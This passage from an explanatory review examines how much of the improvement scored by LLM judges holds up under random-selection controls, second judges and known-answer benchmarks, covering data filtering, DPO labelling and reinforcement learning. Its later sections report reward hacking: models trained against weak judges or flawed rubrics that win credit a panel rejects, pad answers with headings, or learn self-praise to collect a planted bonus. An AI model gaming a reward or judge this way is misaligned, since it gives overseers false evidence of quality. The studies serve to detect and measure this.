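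As a control for the first step, Hua and colleagues drew candidates at random, then rewrote and combined them in the same way. The table shows the average gain across six qualities on the 50 selection questions, measured on a five-point scale.

| Type of set | Candidates ranked by judge | Random candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Three factual demonstrations | 1.32 | 1.21 |
| Two factual, one safety, all in the same style | 1.45 | 1.35 |
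| Two factual, one safety in a refusal style | 1.53 | 1.43 |

Randomly chosen candidates achieved 92% to 93% of the gain, so the judge's ranking added only about 0.1 points. That estimate may be too high because the comparison reused the questions that produced the ranking. The judge's scores still guided the choice of combinations in this control, so the comparison doesn't measure the judge's full contribution.

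On the remaining questions, the three judge-ranked sets raised Llama 2 7B's score by 0.97, 1.09 and 1.18 points over a prompt with no demonstrations. That is 73% to 77% of the gains in the table, if those gains are also for Llama 2 7B and measured from the same starting prompt. GPT-4o was the judge throughout, so these percentages correct for reusing the questions but not the judge.

URIAL's hand-written demonstrations gave most of this improvement without a search. The best set for Llama 2 7B scored 0.01 points higher than URIAL's on that model, 0.10 higher on Mistral 7B and 0.03 lower on OLMo 7B.

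The set of three factual demonstrations did best on AlpacaEval's questions and MT-Bench, but it lowered safety scores from 4.89 with URIAL to 4.13 for Mistral, and from 4.42 to 2.81 for Llama. A developer who looked only at those two benchmarks would have picked this set.

Hua and colleagues attribute its success on AlpacaEval's questions to better content rather than longer answers. But its answers were longer than URIAL's for all three models, by 41% for Mistral. GPT-4o showed little bias toward length or brevity in Soumik's tests, so the gain may still be real, but human raters would need to confirm it. Hua and colleagues also recommend human evaluation.

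Singla and colleagues used one version of GPT-4 Turbo as a judge to guide changes to the system prompt and the answers inside the demonstrations, and another version to score the results. Mistral 7B's average score rose from 3.56 with URIAL to 4.06. Depth rose by 0.98 points and factuality by only 0.22, so much of the gain came from depth, which a judge could easily confuse with length. Scoring with a different version of the same model can't show whether that happened.

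Other recent work on choosing demonstrations addresses different problems. Purohit, V and colleagues (2025) reduce model calls by 87% in *Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning*. *Learning to Select Visual In-Context Demonstrations* (2026) scores demonstrations by the model's error against known answers. In *Easier to Judge than to Find* (2026), the "judge" is a trained predictor of whether the model will succeed at a task with a given set of demonstrations.

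No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used an independent judge to repeat the greedy search or rescore its results. The check would be easy to run. *RainbowPO* (2024) used both GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B as judges on AlpacaEval. Rescoring all eight combinations of model and prompt from the SkillMix search would take 6,440 comparisons.

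## How much survives when a judge filters or labels training data?

A judge that selects training data can affect every later answer, because training changes the model itself, whereas demonstrations influence it only while they are in the prompt. The judge usually selects data without reference to any benchmark, so overfitting to benchmark items is less of a worry. It is harder to tell whether the selection helped, because training on almost any reasonable examples improves a base model. Judge-selected data has beaten random data in some studies, mostly on scores from related judges, but random selection has often done about as well.

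### Filtering 52,000 examples down to 9,000

Alpaca is a set of 52,002 instructions with answers written by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Many of the answers are wrong or irrelevant. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT score the accuracy of each answer from 0 to 5, kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5, and trained LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on them. GPT-4 then compared these models' answers with those of models trained on all of Alpaca, using 730 instructions from four test sets and judging each pair in both orders. It favoured the models trained on the filtered data on all four sets.

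Human raters also preferred the filtered model. Three people compared the 13-billion-parameter models on 160 prompts, and the majority preferred the filtered model on 63, the full-data model on 33 and neither on 64. Chance alone is unlikely to produce such a lead. But the two training sets differed in size as well as content, so the result doesn't show that ChatGPT's choice of examples caused the lead.

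A random-selection control separates the two, as it does for prompts. The developer also trains on an equally large random draw from the same pool, then splits the gain over the starting model into two parts:

total gain = (random − start) + (selected − random)

The first bracket is the value of training on that many examples from the pool. The second is the value of the judge's choices, because both runs have the same amount of training and draw on the same pool. She needs several random draws to know how large a difference would be meaningful, since any one draw can be lucky or unlucky. The control doesn't remove judge bias. If the judge that scores the final answers has the same preferences as the judge that filtered the data, the second bracket includes the effect of those preferences.

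This is also the closest filtering studies come to measuring what share of the gain survives. The selection judge scores training examples, not the trained model's answers, so there is no apparent gain to divide the real gain by.

Chen and colleagues ran the control with 9,000 random examples, and GPT-4 clearly preferred the model trained on the filtered set. The result held when Claude 2 filtered the data and kept about 8,000 examples. The selection judge and the final judge then came from different companies, so a preference peculiar to OpenAI's models is a less likely explanation.

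The differences were smaller on benchmarks with known answers. BBH tests reasoning, DROP reading comprehension, HumanEval programming and MMLU knowledge of academic subjects.

| Benchmark | 7B, random 9k | 7B, filtered 9k | 7B, all 52k | 13B, random 9k | 13B, filtered 9k | 13B, all 52k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 31.9 | 33.8 | 33.0 | 38.6 | 38.9 | 38.7 |
| DROP | 25.9 | 26.0 | 25.9 | 33.4 | 34.4 | 33.8 |
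| HumanEval | 11.6 | 12.2 | 11.7 | 15.2 | 15.9 | 15.7 |
| MMLU | 36.9 | 38.8 | 40.9 | 45.0 | 46.1 | 47.9 |

The filtered data beat the random data in all eight comparisons, by an average of 1.1 points for the smaller model and 0.8 for the larger one. Some margins are tiny. Each of the two HumanEval differences is a single problem out of 164. On MMLU, the full dataset beat the filtered one by about 2 points at both sizes.

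Filtering also changed the mix of topics. It removed 88% of the coding examples, compared with 82% of the dataset as a whole, and the resulting 7-billion-parameter model showed no advantage in coding. A judge that scores examples one at a time cannot keep the topics in balance.

### A rule that only measures length

Selecting examples by answer length worked at least as well as selecting them by ChatGPT's scores. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) compared models trained on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers, the 1,000 examples that ChatGPT had scored highest, and LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples that people had carefully chosen or written. On 1,030 test instructions, both GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 preferred the Llama 2 7B model trained on the longest answers to either of the other two.

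The standard benchmarks are less one-sided. The AlpacaEval 2.0 figures below are win rates without length control.

| Base model | AlpacaEval, all 52k | AlpacaEval, top-scored 1k | AlpacaEval, longest 1k | MT-Bench, all 52k | MT-Bench, top-scored 1k | MT-Bench, longest 1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.7% | 2.7% | 3.2% | 3.74 | 3.63 | 3.96 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.9% | 4.9% | 4.8% | 5.40 | 4.70 | 5.32 |
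| Mistral 7B | 3.4% | 4.9% | 7.1% | 5.35 | 6.06 | 5.80 |

Selecting by length beat selecting by ChatGPT's scores in four of the six comparisons. Most of the AlpacaEval differences could be due to chance, since a 3% win rate on 805 questions has a standard error of about 0.6 points. On another dataset, Evol-Instruct, selecting by score gave a slightly higher AlpacaEval win rate than selecting by length, 4.3% against 4.1%.

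The model trained on the longest examples may win only because it writes longer answers, which judges like. Zhao and colleagues tested this by forcing the rival models to write longer answers and, separately, by using prompts to bring the answers to similar lengths. Both judges still preferred the model trained on the longest examples. Human raters told to ignore length also preferred it, in 71% of 425 votes on 100 instructions, but they compared it only with the model trained on all of Alpaca, not with the one trained on data selected by ChatGPT's scores. On benchmarks with known answers, selecting by length and selecting by ChatGPT's scores gave about the same result for Llama 2 7B, roughly one point above the base model.

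The two rules also picked almost entirely different examples. ChatGPT had given most of the 1,000 longest examples a score of 3.5, so the AlpaGasus threshold of 4.5 would have discarded them. Yet a model trained on the 1,000 longest did at least as well as one trained on the examples ChatGPT scored highest. The score for an answer is therefore a poor guide to what a model will learn from it, because an accurate but very short answer can get full marks and teach the model little.

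### Deita and the value of finer scores

In *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tried to improve the scores themselves. ChatGPT often gave the same mark to answers of different quality when it graded them one at a time. Similar ties hampered selection in Landesberg's tests. Their method, Deita, has four steps.

1. Take 2,000 seed examples and have ChatGPT write five successively more complex versions of each instruction and five successively better versions of each answer.
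2. Show ChatGPT all the versions together and have it rank and score them, which forces it to notice small differences.
3. Train two small models to predict the complexity and quality scores, then apply them to a pool of 300,000 examples.
4. Multiply the two scores and work down from the highest, skipping any example too similar to those already chosen, until there are 6,000.

In one experiment, the team compared ways of scoring answer quality, leaving out complexity and diversity. They selected 6,000 examples from the main pool and from a weaker pool of about 100,000, trained LLaMA 13B on them and measured MT-Bench scores with GPT-4 as the judge.

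| How the 6,000 examples were chosen | Main pool | Weaker pool |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Longest answers | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| ChatGPT's direct scores, from a sample of 50,000 | 5.61 | 4.44 |
| Deita's quality score, from a sample of 50,000 | 5.85 | 5.29 |
| Deita's quality score, from the whole pool | 6.19 | 5.67 |

ChatGPT's direct scores, the AlpaGasus method, did worse than random selection in both pools. Deita's quality score did better. The length rule achieved 97% of the same gain in the weaker pool but only 29% in the main pool. Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 on MT-Bench could easily be due to chance.

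Diversity helped about as much as quality scores did. In a separate test, the team kept complexity and quality close to the pool's average and chose examples only for how much they differed from each other. That raised the MT-Bench score from 5.82 to 6.17, so some of Deita's advantage over random selection probably doesn't come from a judge's scores.

Deita's full method beat random selection on every base model. The table lists the score with random data first and the score with Deita's data second. Every set has 10,000 examples, except the Deita set behind Mistral's known-answer score, which has 6,000.

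| Base model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (original version) | Average on four known-answer benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B | 6.03 → 6.60 | 71.5% → 78.0% | 60.1 → 64.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.78 → 6.79 | 65.2% → 81.1% | 61.3 → 62.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.89 → 7.32 | 56.9% → 81.7% | 61.7 → 64.9 |

The last column is the best evidence that the choices had real value, because no judge scored those answers, but the gains are somewhat uneven. Most of LLaMA's gain comes from a 13-point rise on MMLU, which is surprisingly large for a change in 10,000 training examples. Llama 2's whole gain comes from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and its scores fell on two of the other three benchmarks.

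Liu and colleagues also ran the human comparison that AlpaGasus and the length study lack. Four fellow researchers, who didn't know which model had written which answer, compared Deita with random selection on 100 prompts. They preferred Deita on 34% and random selection on 23%, and found no significant difference on 43%. Liu and colleagues call this a significant advantage, but if the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 34 to 23 would occur nearly one time in five. People may well prefer Deita, but this test is too small to establish it.

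### Later comparisons with random selection

Random selection did better as researchers tested larger pools and more methods. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) selected 10,000 examples with each of several methods and compared the results with five random draws. No method was significantly better than random. If the significance test compared one score per method with five random scores, its p-value could not have fallen below one in six, so this result is weak evidence. The size of the differences is more informative. No method consistently beat random selection by more than about a point.

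*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) found that random selection beat all but two of the methods it tested. The best method, RDS+, uses a model's internal representations, not a judge, to find examples similar to the target tasks. It beat random selection at every selection size, and with 326,000 examples, about 6% of the pool, it nearly matched training on the full pool. Below roughly that size, using the extra computing time to train on more random examples would have worked better.

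In two studies, selecting training examples by score or difficulty had little or no advantage over choosing them at random. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) scored 62,562 reasoning examples for structure and trained a model on the top 15,607. That model averaged 69.5, the same as one trained on all the data, while one trained on 15,607 random examples averaged 69.0. The researchers had predicted that selection would beat random choice by more than two points. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) tested five methods that rank examples by difficulty and found that random selection was consistently competitive and often the best.

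Some recent results favour selection. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), models trained on a tenth of a dataset, chosen by Deita or another selection method, beat the model trained on the full dataset on nearly every evaluation. However, beating the full dataset is an easier test than beating a random tenth of it, because removing most of a redundant dataset does little harm, even at random.

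Most of these later studies rank examples by difficulty, structure or similarity, so they give reason for caution about data selection in general more than about judges. Researchers now use the older methods as baselines. For example, *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025) includes random selection, answer length, Deita and AlpaGasus with GPT-4o-mini as the scorer. But no recent study appears to have repeated the AlpaGasus comparison with a current judge, several random draws and human raters.

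### How a judge's labels train a model

A judge can also label preference pairs by marking which of two answers to a prompt is better. Lee and colleagues (2026) used both LLM judges and reward models for this in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They told their GPT-5 judges to reply with only a 0 or a 1, which rules out ties, so the label for two nearly equal answers is close to random.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on these labels. It keeps a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference and calculates a margin for each preference pair:

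margin = β × [log(P(winner) ÷ P_ref(winner)) − log(P(loser) ÷ P_ref(loser))]

P is the probability that the model being trained would write the answer, and P_ref is the same probability for the reference. The margin is positive if training has made the winner more likely relative to the loser. The constant β controls how strongly the method holds the model near the reference. The loss for one pair is:

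loss = −log(logistic(margin))

At the start, the model and the reference are identical, so every margin is zero and every loss is 0.69. Training lowers the loss by raising the margins, which makes winners more likely and losers less likely.

Each pair pushes the model with a strength proportional to 1 − logistic(margin), so the push is greatest for pairs the model currently gets wrong. This makes mistaken labels damaging. If the model already favours the better answer by a margin of 2, a correct label pushes with a strength of 0.12. If the judge picks the wrong answer, the margin becomes −2 and the push is 0.88, about seven times as strong and in the wrong direction. The formula has no term for how sure the judge was, so DPO would give even the unstable verdicts in Yorke's reruns full weight.

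### Large gains on Arena-Hard, small ones elsewhere

The judge that labels the pairs is often closely related to the judge that scores the trained model. *Style Outweighs Substance* tested whether gains in judge scores carry over to questions with known answers. Feuer and colleagues combined 19 existing benchmarks into SOS-Bench, which has 152,380 test items on world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They took three versions of Llama 3 8B, each fine-tuned on a different dataset, and measured how scores changed after DPO on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with GPT-4 ratings.

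| Fine-tuning dataset | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | +8.1 | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Magpie | +22.8 | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 |
| UltraChat | +4.6 | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 |

Arena-Hard scores, which GPT-4 Turbo assigned, rose every time, while world knowledge fell every time by more than the margin of error. The changes in instruction following were all within the margin. Safety improved clearly for Magpie and only slightly for the others. The Arena-Hard gains may be real, because SOS-Bench doesn't measure tone, clarity or usefulness, but the results show that a model can gain 23 points from a judge while losing knowledge. Part of the gain could also come from preference leakage, in which a judge favours models trained on data from a related model.

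The amount of fine-tuning data predicted SOS-Bench scores better than how the data was curated. Arena-Hard was the only measure that did not follow this pattern. Prompt diversity also appeared to matter. A model trained on 400,000 mathematics examples scored 3.3 on mathematics, while two general-purpose models scored 10.7 and 13.8. However, a model trained on another specialist dataset scored 13.0. These comparisons can't establish what caused the differences in scores, because they used models released by other developers, whose datasets differ in much more than size and diversity.

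Deita seems to contradict this, since its MT-Bench score with 3,000 selected examples matched the score with all 300,000. The disagreement may come partly from the use of different measures. MT-Bench relies on a judge, and when AlpaGasus cut its data by 82%, GPT-4 preferred the resulting model while the MMLU score fell. In the later *Large-Scale Data Selection*, RDS+ needed more than a million selected examples to beat training on the full pool, so size and selection both seem to matter.

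### How much the choice of pairs adds

In *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report one of the clearest successes for selection, with a random-selection control. They used a version of UltraFeedback with pairs labelled on separate qualities, and trained a small reward model for each quality, with a correction for length. They kept the 30% of pairs on which the reward models for the other qualities agreed most strongly with the label. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0.

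| Training data | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.1% | 14.0% |
| Random 30% of pairs | 14.7% | 19.6% |
| Selected 30% of pairs | 21.0% | 26.1% |
| All pairs | 15.2% | 21.1% |

The length-controlled win rate rose by 12.1 points, of which training on random pairs accounts for 5.6 and the choice of pairs for 6.5. A developer who hadn't also trained on random pairs might have credited all 12.1 points to her selection method. The split varies between datasets. On HelpSteer, where both subsets contained half the pairs, random pairs added only 0.3 points and the choice of pairs added 3.6.

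When Zhang and colleagues reversed the rule and kept the pairs with the most disagreement, the trained model did worse than the starting model. This fits how DPO treats bad labels. Selection may help here mainly by removing mislabeled pairs.

It is less certain that people would see the full 6.5-point gain. The labels come from GPT-4's ratings, and GPT-4 Turbo judges AlpacaEval 2.0, so the method may partly be selecting the pairs that most clearly reflect GPT-4's preferences. Comparing against random selection can't remove this bias. The method also beat random selection on private data from Taobao Live, a shopping service, but that result has no reported human check either.

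### Random pairs against active selection

*Random Is Hard to Beat* tests a different way of choosing pairs, active preference learning, which aims to use a limited number of labels on the most informative pairs. In the version that Oh and colleagues tested, the model generates several answers to each prompt. The method keeps the prompts on which the model is least certain what to write, then picks the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward, which is β times the log ratio in the DPO formula. The judge labels those pairs, the model trains on them, and the cycle repeats with answers from the updated model. The control labels the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

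The study covers harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, with models of up to 7 billion parameters and three runs per setting. The judges were three sizes of GPT-5 and three reward models: a weak one based on DeBERTa, a strong one called Skywork and a safety model called Beaver. Seven benchmarks with known answers measured whether the models kept their general abilities.

Every win rate in the study comes from the judge that labelled the model's training pairs. One passage in the methods mentions a separate judge for evaluation, but the experimental set-up and the appendix both describe a single judge that labels the pairs and computes the win rate, and a figure caption describes the GPT-5 models as both annotator and evaluator. Each win rate is the share of comparisons the trained model wins against the starting model, so 0.5 means no change.

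The weakest judge gave some of the highest win rates. These are the averages for DeBERTa on harmlessness, with the change in benchmark accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Random pairs, win rate | Random pairs, accuracy | Active selection, win rate | Active selection, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.74 | −11.5 | 0.97 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.98 | −5.3 | 0.97 | −2.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.79 | −12.4 | 0.97 | −0.4 |

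Oh and colleagues write that win rates under this judge were often above 0.9 while accuracy fell by more than ten points, but none of the averages in their results shows both. The two largest losses come with win rates of 0.74 and 0.79, and the runs behind them varied widely. Llama's figures would fit two runs that lost about 2 points and a third that lost about 30. Qwen3 is a more reliable example because its three runs with random pairs gave similar results. The judge almost always preferred it to the starting model, although its accuracy had fallen by 5 points.

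In an extreme case, with Beaver as the training judge, Gemma's answers shrank from an average of 206 characters until, by step 500, all 16 sampled answers were empty. Its win rate had risen above 0.70, presumably because an empty answer can't be harmful.

A stronger reward model did not always prevent such losses. With Skywork, average accuracy on general instructions fell by 9 to 10 points in five of the six combinations of model and selection method, again with very large variation between runs. DeBERTa caused no average loss on helpfulness. With the three GPT-5 judges, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on general instructions changed by at most 0.3 points. This result is better than the loss of knowledge Feuer and colleagues measured, although the models, benchmarks and training methods all differ.

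Active selection had no consistent advantage over random selection. Random pairs gave the higher average win rate in 17 of the study's 27 comparisons, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. On general instructions, the GPT-5 judges gave win rates of 0.53 to 0.58 for random pairs and 0.49 to 0.52 for actively selected pairs, so by this measure the actively selected pairs barely improved the model. Each cycle of selection and training also took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection, about a 20-fold difference.

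Active selection protected Llama and Gemma from the worst losses in the table above, and Oh and colleagues suggest it may make training more stable for fragile models. But this benefit is unreliable. On general instructions with DeBERTa as the judge, Llama lost an average of 9.4 points with active selection and gained 1.1 with random pairs.

The random control in this study tests only the choice of pairs. The same judge labelled the random pairs and the actively chosen ones, so any harm from its preferences could affect both. To measure the effect of the labels, a developer would have to get a second judge or human raters to relabel the same pairs, then train another model on the new labels.

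## What happens when a model is trained hard against one judge?

The judge's scores shape the model much more directly in reinforcement learning than in preference training. The model writes several answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. The updated model then writes the next answers.

Training a model against one judge puts the same kind of pressure on the judge's errors as selection does, but much more of it. A developer who compares twenty system prompts on 500 questions collects 10,000 judged answers and makes one choice. A single medical training run described below collected about a million judged answers, and each batch of scores changed the model before it wrote the next batch of answers. Most prompt tuning applies far less pressure, but the training studies are useful because they score checkpoints (saved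 versions of the model) with a second judge throughout training, which shows how the real part of a gain changes as the pressure grows.

### The rise and fall of true reward

The 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues set the pattern for later work. Human ratings were too expensive to collect at every step, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models and tracked the large one's score, which they treated as the true reward.

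They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n selection. To measure how far each method had moved the model's answers from their starting point, they used KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n it has a simple formula:

KL = ln(n) − (n − 1) ÷ n

With d as the square root of KL, the true reward R followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

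reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln(d))

The constant α describes the early improvement, and β describes the effect that later counteracts it. Larger reward models had a smaller β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

The formula also shows what happens to the surviving share. The small reward model's own score rose roughly in a straight line with d. If it rises by p points per unit of d, then for best-of-n:

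surviving share = (α − β × d) ÷ p

Here the share starts at α ÷ p and keeps falling, whereas in the four-part score model it stays the same however many candidates the developer tries. True reward peaks at d = α ÷ 2β, where the share is half its starting value. The developer cannot detect this peak from the score being optimised, because that score is still rising.

Gao and colleagues attribute the initial shortfall to regressional Goodhart and most of the later decline to extremal Goodhart. Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. But the two methods looked similar when the team plotted true reward against the small reward model's score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits direct preference optimisation, with GPT-4 win rates as the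 true reward.

### Training against a weak and a strong judge

Newer studies often replace the single score with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for each prompt. A criterion for a medical question might be that the answer names at least three symptoms. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three models not used in training, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the checkpoints with the same rubrics. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

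Their main measure is the exploitation rate. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge now marks it as met but didn't 25 training steps earlier. The rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
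| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training, most of the new credit from the weak judge was for criteria that three stronger models agreed the answer had not met. Larger models were no less affected, and in medicine the rate of such credit rose by about 25 points for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

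The level of the rate is harder to interpret than its rise. Verdicts that have just switched from "not met" to "met" include more than their share of random mistakes, so the rate would be above zero even if the model had not learned to exploit the judge. The rate can also rise because the model has run out of real improvements to make. But the reward curves show that these two effects don't fully explain what happened. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's score kept rising.

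HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, provides a more independent check because its questions, rubrics and judge (GPT-4.1) were all different.

| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost about 19% of its gain. The paper reports 25%, but its published scores work out to 19%. The model still finished 6.3 points above its starting score, compared with 10.2 points for the model trained with the strong judge. Each setting was run only once, so the exact figures could change with another random seed.

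An ordinary test of the two judges would have given little warning of this difference. Mahmoud and colleagues compared them with pass-or-fail labels from medical and science experts, using macro-F1, where 100 means perfect agreement. The strong judge scored 80 in both fields, about the same as the panel members, and the weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. Yet the weak judge gave about seven times as much wrong credit during training as the strong one. The expert labels covered answers from older GPT-4 models, so they couldn't show how either judge would handle answers from a model trained on its scores.

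Liu and colleagues fine-tuned small Qwen3 models to imitate a larger judge, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained other models against these small judges. The small judges that reasoned before scoring agreed with gpt-oss-120b only slightly more often than those that scored immediately. Training against the judges that scored immediately produced the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues had described. Training against the reasoning judges produced models that gpt-oss-120b rated highly, but those models had learned to write answers that mislead other judges too.

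### When the rubric leaves something out

Even training under the strong judge did not guarantee better answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original medical model with the one trained under the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but the same three judges preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it.

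| Quality, rated 1 to 7 without the rubric | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain format, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational, because the team didn't train another model on rubrics with a different balance.

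However, the judges without the rubric were told to rate conciseness and pay special attention to false claims, so they penalised long answers more directly than the rubrics did. No humans compared the two models' answers. The result was also milder on HealthBench questions, where the trained model's overall rating fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02, and the panel's majority preferred the original on 57% of the prompts where it had a preference.

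The comparison still shows that the usual checks can miss a flaw in the rubric. A developer can replace the questions and the judge but keep the same rubric. If that rubric leaves out something important, a second judge that applies it correctly will confirm the gain.

### Why diverging curves matter more than a gap

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3 models on rubrics from the same collection, again with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded each model's answers to questions from other benchmarks. On the hard part of HealthBench, both judges' scores for the 8-billion-parameter model rose at first. Claude's scores peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. On a science benchmark, Claude's scores fell about 22 points from their peak.

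The gap between the judges on the medical questions widened from 29 to 44 points, but Yang and colleagues don't rely on its size, because a difference in strictness could produce a gap without any exploitation. A fixed difference in strictness can't, however, make one curve fall while the other rises.

The argument also holds if one judge responds more strongly than the other to the same improvement. That would make one curve steeper, but both curves would still rise and fall together.

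Diverging curves don't show which judge is right, though. If GPT-4o-mini scores long answers higher and Claude scores them lower, the curves will separate as answers grow, regardless of what people would prefer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that the second judge's errors change as the model changes, so they also examined the answers. Late in training, the answers were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer hit the length limit. Answers like these are unlikely to be an improvement that Claude scored too low.

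If the second judge's score levels off while the first judge's keeps rising, the later gains are already suspect. When both scores rise together, that does not show as clearly that the gains are real, because a bias that the two judges share can raise both.

### What Rubric Dropout recovers

The method the paper is named after removes a random part of each rubric at every training step. The judge grades all the answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only some of the time, while an answer that is better in many ways scores well whichever criteria remain.

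The table gives Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model. The late score is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Training | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% dropped | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping half the criteria recovered about two-thirds of the late loss in medicine and two-fifths in science. The peaks barely changed, so the method mainly slows the decline. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained nothing from it in medicine. Each condition was run once, as in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues.

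Stopping training at the right time would have worked better than dropout. The model trained on the full rubric scored 31.2 and 67.5 at its peaks, well above the late scores of any dropout run. But finding those peaks took a judge that costs about 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. A developer who stops where the second judge's score is highest has also used that judge for selection, so the peak score tends to be too high (the winner's curse). She needs new questions and a third judge to check it.

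Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that needs no second judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how likely it is to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. But the signal can't detect a bad rubric, because it measures only how well the model has absorbed the one it was given.

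### Tests where the bias or the answer is known

Every study so far used another model as its standard of truth, so the disagreement between judges could come from the second judge's errors. Two studies avoid much of this problem.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted the bias themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds a known bonus to an ordinary judge's score:

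training score = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus was 1 if the answer had a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself and a particular format. For each feature, the team trained Qwen3-4B once on an instruction-following dataset and once on HealthBench. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to collect the bonus while its clean score stalled or fell.

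The table shows the step where this began and the final score on a benchmark for the same kind of task. IFBench checks whether answers follow precise instructions.

| Training data and planted feature | Onset | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, before training | – | 31.7 (IFBench) |
| Instructions, no planted feature | – | 33.3 |
| Instructions, certain words | Step 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions, format | Step 301 | 27.3 |
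| Instructions, self-praise | Step 478 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench, before training | – | 42.8 (HealthBench) |
| HealthBench, no planted feature | – | 47.4 |
| HealthBench, blessings | Step 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench, certain words | Step 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | Step 460 | 36.1 |

On HealthBench, the model gained 4.6 points when trained without a bonus and 1.6 with a bonus for certain words, but lost 6.7 with a bonus for self-praise. Because the runs differed only in the bonus, it is the most likely cause of the lower scores.

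The model learned to produce a feature sooner if its good answers already tended to have it, because training reinforced the feature along with those answers before the bonus had much effect. The team suspects that in the two runs where the model never learned to earn the bonus, the feature was too rare for training to reinforce. A judge's bias can therefore stay hidden for hundreds of steps, and a short trial run may miss it.

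Some of the damage did not show up in Arena-Hard scores. The model trained for self-praise on the instruction data scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, while the cleanly trained model scored 8.5, even though the cleanly trained model did better on IFBench.

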